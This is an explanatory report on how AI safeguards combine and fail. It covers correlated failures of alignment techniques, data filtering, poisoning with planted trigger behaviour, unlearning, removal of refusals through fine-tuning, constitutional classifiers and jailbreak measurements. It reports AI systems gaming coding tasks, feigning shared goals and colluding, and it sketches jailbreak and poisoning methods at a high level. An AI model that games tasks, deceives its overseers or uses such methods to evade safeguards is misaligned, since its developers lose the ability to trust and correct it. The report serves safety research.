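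The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in a 2004 article in *Risk Analysis*. Guards may leave the work to their colleagues, and managers may take more risks because they feel better protected. A larger force is also more likely to include someone who would help a thief. Experimental evidence suggests that a second person can add less than expected. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a flight simulation in which people worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice. The pairs were no better than individuals at avoiding the resulting errors.

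Extra layers also make a system harder to understand. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents in complex systems by interacting unexpectedly with other parts. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose designers had added metal plates at a late stage as a safety measure. In 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

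*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) applies this concern to AI, pointing out that more components give attackers more to exploit and make the whole defence harder to check. For example, an AI filter that reads suspicious documents can itself be vulnerable to prompt injection, and a monitoring system that stores users' conversations creates a new target for data theft.

Complacency is not inevitable. In the 1980s, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, where crews handled planes, fuel and weapons on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. Crew members constantly checked one another's work, which the researchers saw as one reason for the good record. But the crews also trained all the time and spoke up about mistakes. An AI company that adds a human reviewer would need to measure whether the reviewer catches what the filters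 miss, for instance by occasionally inserting test cases.

### Do alignment techniques fail for the same reasons?

Besides filters and reviewers, which act on a model from outside, developers use alignment techniques to make the model itself behave as they intend. If these techniques share weaknesses, combining them may give much less protection than one would expect from their number.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gave an early warning against relying on one technique. It found that better methods could fix some problems of training on human ratings, but that others are inherent to the technique, including people's inability to judge difficult work. In one experiment it cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues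 therefore recommended several layers of protection. They also noted that human raters can make the same mistakes as one another and that AI raters can share weaknesses that people don't have, but they didn't identify which techniques would fail together.

Dung and Mai took up that question in October 2025. Dung is a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Mai is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Bonn. As far as they knew, nobody had studied it systematically for AI safety before. They chose seven techniques:

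- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI does the rating according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
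- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, and then uses the combined result to train a stronger system;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them;
- Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that would explain the world and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own.

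They then listed seven failure modes, defined as conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode, they judged from how the technique works whether it was vulnerable. For example, they decided that collusion between AI systems did not endanger training on human feedback, because people give the ratings. They judged debate vulnerable to very capable AI because a human still has to follow the arguments.

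| Failure mode | Techniques they judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares people's goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
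| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| The model extends its training to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

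The three techniques easiest to add to current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all of their failure modes. Dung and Mai concluded that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They judged Scientist AI and iterated amplification to have fewer weaknesses, but companies in a competitive market are unlikely to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggested that publicly funded projects might.

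They also saw promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode the two share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. They argued that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. This follows from the probability argument, since the technique with unusual weaknesses may catch what the others miss. They added that if most techniques turn out to fail together, developers should proceed more cautiously with systems that could cause a catastrophe.

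Dung and Mai ran no experiments, which is the main limit of their work. They call their analysis exploratory and uncertain, and some of their judgements are inconsistent. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their grid, but write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, five of the seven techniques are vulnerable to early deception, not four, and iterated amplification looks much less attractive.

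A yes-or-no grid also can't give the probability that all the techniques fail. For that, a developer would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability, yet one might fail nearly every time and the other only occasionally. A technique's cost is a different kind of problem, because it is mainly a reason never to install it.

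Some of the combinations may not be possible either. Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas current models get most of their abilities in pre-training. The study also covers only ways of training or designing a model, so it provides little evidence about whether a filter or an account ban would fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai regard monitoring and testing as promising additions because they are so different from these methods.

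### Can layers hold against more capable systems?

Most of the argument so far applies to human attackers and today's models. A harder case is an AI system that works against its developers and is more capable than its overseers. Some researchers think layering cannot be enough in that case, especially against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field).

One reason is that if each of ten layers has a 99% chance of failing against such a system, the chance that all of them fail is still about 90%, even if they are completely independent. OscarD argues that no number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a state's hackers if they can use flaws that nobody else knows about, so one very secure layer would be better. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong compares relying on many weak layers to lining up six children in front of a tank.

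*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the most developed case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people get only one attempt at a project if failure prevents them from trying again. They can test the parts many times beforehand, but the real attempt still happens under new conditions. For instance, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, just before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel had most likely leaked into the wrong pipes during the 11-month flight, in conditions that tests on Earth would not have fully reproduced.

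Yudkowsky thinks backup measures do not remove the problem, because they can fail too. Engineers could send the Viking 1 lander new software after it reached Mars. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna at the spacecraft relaying its signals. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, France had built forts, reformed its army and planned for a German invasion before 1940, but together these measures were one attempt, and France had no chance to improve them after its defeat.

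For AI, this means that failure rates measured on weaker systems may be wrong for the first system that could overpower its overseers, and wrong for every layer at once. The layers could then fail together from a common cause that no test had revealed. Based on similar worries, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls for governments to build the ability to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and eventually to use that ability.

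Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* offers the most detailed reply. It proposes that developers examine a model at several points in training with many largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if necessary. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of unfinished versions showed that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed the problem.

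Under this plan, a layer only has to give a warning while there is still time to respond, even if it can't stop every dangerous action. Anthropic thinks about half a dozen well-made methods could provide such warnings for systems roughly as capable as human experts. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that releasing gradually more capable systems gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from real use.

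*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues that even a very capable system would have difficulty defeating all of its developers' defences together, because it would not know exactly which ones they were using. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since researchers publish many of their methods and models train on published text. Anthropic recommends a more demanding test, in which researchers who know every safeguard try to build a dangerous model that gets past them all.

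Anthropic also admits that repeated retraining can undermine the plan, because the developers may eventually produce a dangerous model that the checks miss. The risk depends on how often training produces dangerous models. Suppose the checks miss 5% of dangerous models and pass every safe one, and the developers keep retraining until a model passes. The model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous if half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model, and about a 49% chance if 95% of attempts do.

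The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, readers quoted earlier arguments by Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith that developers can learn from failures they survive. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied this, and that what matters is whether developers will learn enough before a failure they can't survive. His historical examples can't settle that, because they show that careful people with several safeguards sometimes fail, but not how likely AI developers are to fail.

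Anthropic does not claim that its plan would work for systems far beyond human ability. It expects both the training methods and the checks to become less reliable at that point, and hopes that earlier AI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) questions this hope, because AI researchers that share the same weights, data and training may make more similar mistakes than human researchers would. The remaining mistakes may also be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a thousand AI reviewers could be little better than one, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes, as copies of a single filter would.

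## Controlled tests of safeguards in data and training

The probability argument depends on measured failure rates. Most measurements for safeguards that act on the training data or the model itself come from controlled tests. Researchers make several versions of a model that differ in one safeguard, attack them in the same way and compare the results. Testing data filtering requires training at least two models from scratch, so researchers usually use models much smaller than commercial ones.

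### How a data filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for keeping a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. It has four steps:

1. The researchers took 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and used a language model to draw up a list of specialist terms from them.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
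3. A small language model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, including ordinary biology texts that it should leave alone.
4. The program removed the documents that scored above a set threshold and kept the rest.

Searching for terms is quick but crude, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles about food hygiene. The third step keeps many of those articles in the training data. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. A developer who would rather remove too much than too little can skip the third step, and O'Brien and colleagues did so for the main part of training. For the final part, they tried filtering with and without it. The list of terms alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and the full process removed 5.0%.

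It is hard to tell how far companies follow this practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one model whose developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future models.

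### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They compared models trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, and with versions of the unfiltered model that had extra safeguards. One safeguard was circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal processing but other topics leave it unchanged. Some versions also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and then trains it not to give them.

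The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Choosing the longest answer every time gave a score of 46%, so they first dropped the questions that a model could answer by guesswork. In a stricter version, where the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common sense.

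The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the removed topics. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other safeguards could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered-out knowledge.

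Because the models had the same design and the same amount of training, the filter very likely caused the difference. This is better evidence of cause than the hospital study of catheter infections, which had no control group. But the models were weak by commercial standards, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original biology questions. The questions also test knowledge of facts, which is only part of what making a weapon requires, and other attacks might have worked better than those the researchers tried.

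Filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied with a question. The researchers produced 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, which matters because many AI systems can now search the web. Circuit breaking made models much worse at answering, even with the summary. The two safeguards have different weaknesses, and Dung and Mai recommend this kind of combination. Together they protected against more attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

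O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right papers needs the model less. That is only partly reassuring, because a model might also help a beginner understand those papers.

Filtering was less successful in experiments on unwanted behaviour. Models whose training data contained less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models whose data contained more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on specialist facts because they come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources, whereas producing insults requires no precise knowledge.

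### Scale, labelling errors and the cost of reversal

Experiments suggest that filtering training data has a bigger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small cannot show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. On medical text, their largest model trained without medical words and phrases did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Their largest model trained without the whole documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

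Rathi and Radford also checked whether filtering interferes with refusal training. A model trained on data with medical phrases removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. How a developer filters data can therefore make a later safeguard work better or worse.

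Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They think small models mostly learn general features of language, which can be learned from any text, while larger models also learn more specialist knowledge, for which they need the specialist texts.

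Commercial models are far larger still, and the trend may not continue at their size. Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so a few dangerous documents that slip through may be enough to teach them the unwanted material. Roland and colleagues tested an extreme case by labelling only half of the training data, so the filter missed much of the unwanted material. The filtered model did as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

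Both teams propose an alternative that is less affected by such mistakes. They give each sensitive subject its own small set of parameters and steer what the model learns about the subject into that set, which the developer can later switch off. In the test with half the labels, this method reduced the figure from 85% to 60%. Roland and colleagues suspect that unlabelled texts on a subject mostly change the parameters that already specialise in it.

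Even a good filter may be cheap to undo. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predictions about viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, though most of the loss in the largest model concerned a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the ability for no more than about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it could also reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100.

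O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that data might be the main obstacle. The dataset and questions in their experiment had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would presumably be harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. If they are right, a filter's protection depends mainly on how hard it is to find the texts it removes elsewhere.

### Poisoned training data

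A filter for dangerous knowledge offers little protection against data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to make the model misbehave. These documents can get past the filter because they need not contain dangerous facts. The planted behaviour often appears only in response to a particular phrase, so the model can seem normal in tests.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of four sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase, was harmless in itself.

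The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no less effective on them. The table gives approximate figures for models trained on the standard amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that came from 250 poisoned documents |
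|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked.

A developer therefore cannot rely on the size of a dataset for protection. Limiting unverified sources to a tiny percentage of the data would not help much, and neither would spot checks. If a reviewer reads one document in every thousand, the sample has only about a 22% chance of including any of the attacker's 250 documents, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Developers need to know where their documents come from, which depends partly on data providers, and they need to look for hidden behaviour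 in the finished model. They have the advantage of being able to examine both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

Later safety training is not a dependable backup for checks on the data. In a smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened planted behaviour, but they did not test whether it lasts through the rest of a commercial model's training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test in which training on clean examples of people's preferences switched off a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, cites a study in which three of four kinds of behaviour planted in pre-training outlasted later safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues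 (2026) found that behaviour planted in pre-training could survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, more strongly in the larger ones, and that ordinary tests of ability did not reveal it.

### Refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and adjusts its weights until it tends to respond the same way. Beam's developers used a variant in which they trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, then trained a single model to learn from both.

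In adversarial training, the developer creates jailbreaks and trains the model to resist the ones that work. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues published companies' own figures for attacks on major models released since spring 2024. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts had fallen slightly over time but was still about half. The companies also changed other things about their models, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

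Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model already has. One method pushes the model's internal response to a dangerous topic towards random noise while preserving its response to other topics. Circuit breaking works in a similar way, and in the Deep Ignorance experiment it did about as well as filtering until the researchers modified the models.

Unlearning seems to hide much of the targeted knowledge instead of erasing it. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times fewer tokens to restore medical knowledge to their largest model after unlearning than after removing medical phrases from the training data, and the gap grew with model size. When Roland and colleagues tested another unlearning method on a model with 800 million parameters, fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

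Refusals are just as fragile. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, and searched for the most damaging settings. They counted only modifications that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a general test, because a model that answers everything badly poses little threat. They then rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific, convincing compliance. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most damaging modification. In a few early tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size doesn't appear to help.

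Five of the 21 models had received extra training to make their refusals harder to remove. This clearly lowered the worst score in only one of them, by 0.12, and it also cut that model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues tried seven defences of this kind on three other models, and most of the defences also failed. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one defence reduced the score in such a test from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may still be useful when a business fine-tunes a model on data that happens to include a few harmful examples.

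Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work, which found that researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best ones last only several hundred when other teams test them. The figure of 10,000 steps from the Deep Ignorance experiment may be too optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter and Hossain and colleagues did not include filtered models in their comparison. The later studies do agree that filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning.

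### Why these layers matter most for open-weight models

Filters and monitoring do not protect a downloaded model, so an open-weight model has only the safeguards built in through its data and training. An attacker can try to defeat those safeguards in private, for as long as they like.

People already modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that altered image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so anyone may soon be able to download models with the abilities that worry developers of closed models.

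On the current evidence, refusal training in an open-weight model mainly stops people who are unable or unwilling to retrain it. Filtering the training data makes an attack harder, because the attacker also has to find the texts that were removed. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, so a developer who plans to publish a capable model has a strong case for using it, and for adding circuit breaking to cover some of its gaps.

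The developer must decide what to remove before training begins. In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a subject in advance, such as virology or medicine. If someone discovers a new kind of misuse after release, the developer can filter the data only for the next model.

Removable parameters might make the decision easier. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive parameters before publishing a model and keep them in a version for approved users. They have not tested this on models as large as the leading ones, and they warn that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap heavily.

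Filtering can help with closed models too. If an attacker gets past the refusals or steals the weights, a filtered model has less knowledge that could be used for harm. The model can still use information supplied in a question, which could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and withhold the database from everyone else.

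## Controlled tests of safeguards at deployment, singly and combined

The safeguards around a closed model can change at any time, unlike a filter on the training data. They are also easier to test, because researchers can attack the same model with a safeguard switched on and then off.

### One request through six safeguards

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that will lock a hospital's patient records until the hospital pays a ransom. A fully layered system has six safeguards that could stop this.

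The first safeguard applies before the user types anything. The company decides what each account can do, sometimes after checking the user's identity. For example, a verified security firm might get a version with fewer restrictions than the standard one.

The request then goes to an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The filter would almost certainly block the request as it stands, so the person calls the job an authorised security test and asks for only part of the program. If that gets past the filter, the model may still refuse because of its training. If the model starts to answer, an output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence.

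The last two safeguards work more slowly. Monitoring software reviews the account's activity over days or weeks and may find that the person has also asked for the other parts. A staff member then reads the flagged conversations and decides whether to close the account or, in a severe case, tell the police.

The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, covers all six. It describes the limits of each and reports that developers typically combine several.

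| Safeguard | Information available to it | Common weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access tiers | Who the user is | One person can open several accounts, and checks reduce privacy |
| Input filter | The request, and sometimes the earlier conversation | Attackers reword requests or split them into parts |
| The model's own training | The whole conversation | Jailbreaks |
| Output filter | The answer | Attackers get the model to disguise its answer |
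| Account monitoring | Activity over days or weeks | Attackers use several accounts, and stored conversations are a privacy risk |
| Human review | Flagged conversations | It is slow and hard to expand |

These safeguards use different information, which gives some reason to expect that they miss different things. For example, a filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish a security tester who has permission to attack a network from a criminal who does not, because both may type the same words.

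Anthropic faced this difficulty in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The model's filters sort requests about computer security into four groups, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. One group covers work that is routine for security professionals but very useful to criminals, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. Anthropic expects to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. The filters also block many less risky requests as a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A weak identity layer therefore burdens honest users, because the company has to compensate with stricter filters.

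### Testing constitutional classifiers

Some of the most detailed tests of filters come from Anthropic, which sells the models the filters protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that learn from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

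A language model without refusal training writes many questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates them, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. The researchers train an input filter and an output filter on the results. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

The output filter can't wait for the complete answer, because users see the text as the model produces it. After each token, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate exceeds a set threshold.

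Anthropic first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a possible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

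However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues then made a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of harmless topics. They ran an automated test using jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including types absent from the filters' training. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% succeeded with the filters.

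In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak for this first generation of filters.

Even partial protection can matter if an attacker needs help with many steps. The best participant in the prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, using several methods. Sharma and colleagues therefore considered an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all n steps is 0.6ⁿ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. But the steps are not independent if one jailbreak works on every question, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

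### The newer system

Further tests by Anthropic showed that the two filters shared a weakness. Each checked only one side of the conversation, and some answers look harmful only when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single filter that checks the question and answer together. This worked better but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair. To reduce that, they added a first check that needs little computing power and used the larger filter only on conversations that the first check flagged.

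In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a language model is writing, it produces a long series of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

harm score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, it needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate language model. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second filter, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

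In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
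| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. They found four such methods for the separate filters, after 27 hours of work on average. Those filters had the same general design as the prototype that nobody had fully beaten, but Anthropic had set them to refuse far fewer requests. A filter's record under very strict settings is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a product.

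The fall in cost is large and clear. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in security is less certain because it is based on finding a single serious flaw. If the final system had the same flaw rate as the separate filters, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The later rounds also used different questions and rewards.

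Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published for the first-generation system to 0.05% for the new one. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the fall is only about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the new one. The new rate is still low, since a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500, compared with the 30,000 wrongly blocked in the earlier example of three independent filters.

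Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though only with substantial effort. A jailbreak can also make a model less useful. In one test, two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Developers can't count on this effect, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that a well-resourced attacker can evade deployed filters while the model keeps nearly all of its ability.

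### How much effort an attack takes

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* collected companies' figures under the broad heading of prompt injection. About half of the attacks in these figures succeeded within ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and halving that rate would still let about 30% of attackers succeed within ten tries.

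Repeated attempts may be especially easy with prompt injection in the narrower sense, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, because the same text can reach thousands of people's AI systems. Closing accounts doesn't help much, since the account that receives the instructions belongs to the victim.

The closest comparison across companies for 2026 is the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which covers jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested leading models in July 2026 with combinations of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. It generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyberattacks.

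| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

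A model that scores zero may still be vulnerable, because finding no successful jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. FAR.AI counted more than 100 million possible combinations, so several hundred thousand could still work. It also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which take more resources but can be more effective against strong safeguards. Its automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people, though this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the models.

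FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the testers attacked each system as a whole, so their results can't show how much any layer contributed. The companies may also differ in how they train their models and how quickly they fix reported flaws.

Progress in one area does not always carry over to others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, and none were in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

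Another way to measure a safeguard is to time experts who try to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this for leading models. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), reports that AISI took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and about 7 hours, 40 times as long, in another released six months later. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

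Seven hours is a modest obstacle for a determined expert. A beginner would presumably need longer, unless someone shared a working method. On one model, AISI's experts needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. This suggests that developers have put most of their effort into a few extreme dangers, and that a good result for biology is little evidence of protection against, for example, fraud.

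Davies found only a weak connection between models' general ability and their resistance to jailbreaks, with differences in ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. He attributes improvements in resistance mainly to effort and investment, such as building separate classifiers. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The number of jailbreaks and the time needed to find one don't measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that led a model to discover a famous software flaw of 2021 would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw. Today it would score 0, because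 ordinary security software detects the flaw.

### Do the gains multiply?

If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so each new one blocks the same share of the remaining attacks as it would block of all attacks if used alone. Sharma and colleagues came close to testing this when they added safeguards one at a time and ran a random sample of the prompts from their prototype test.

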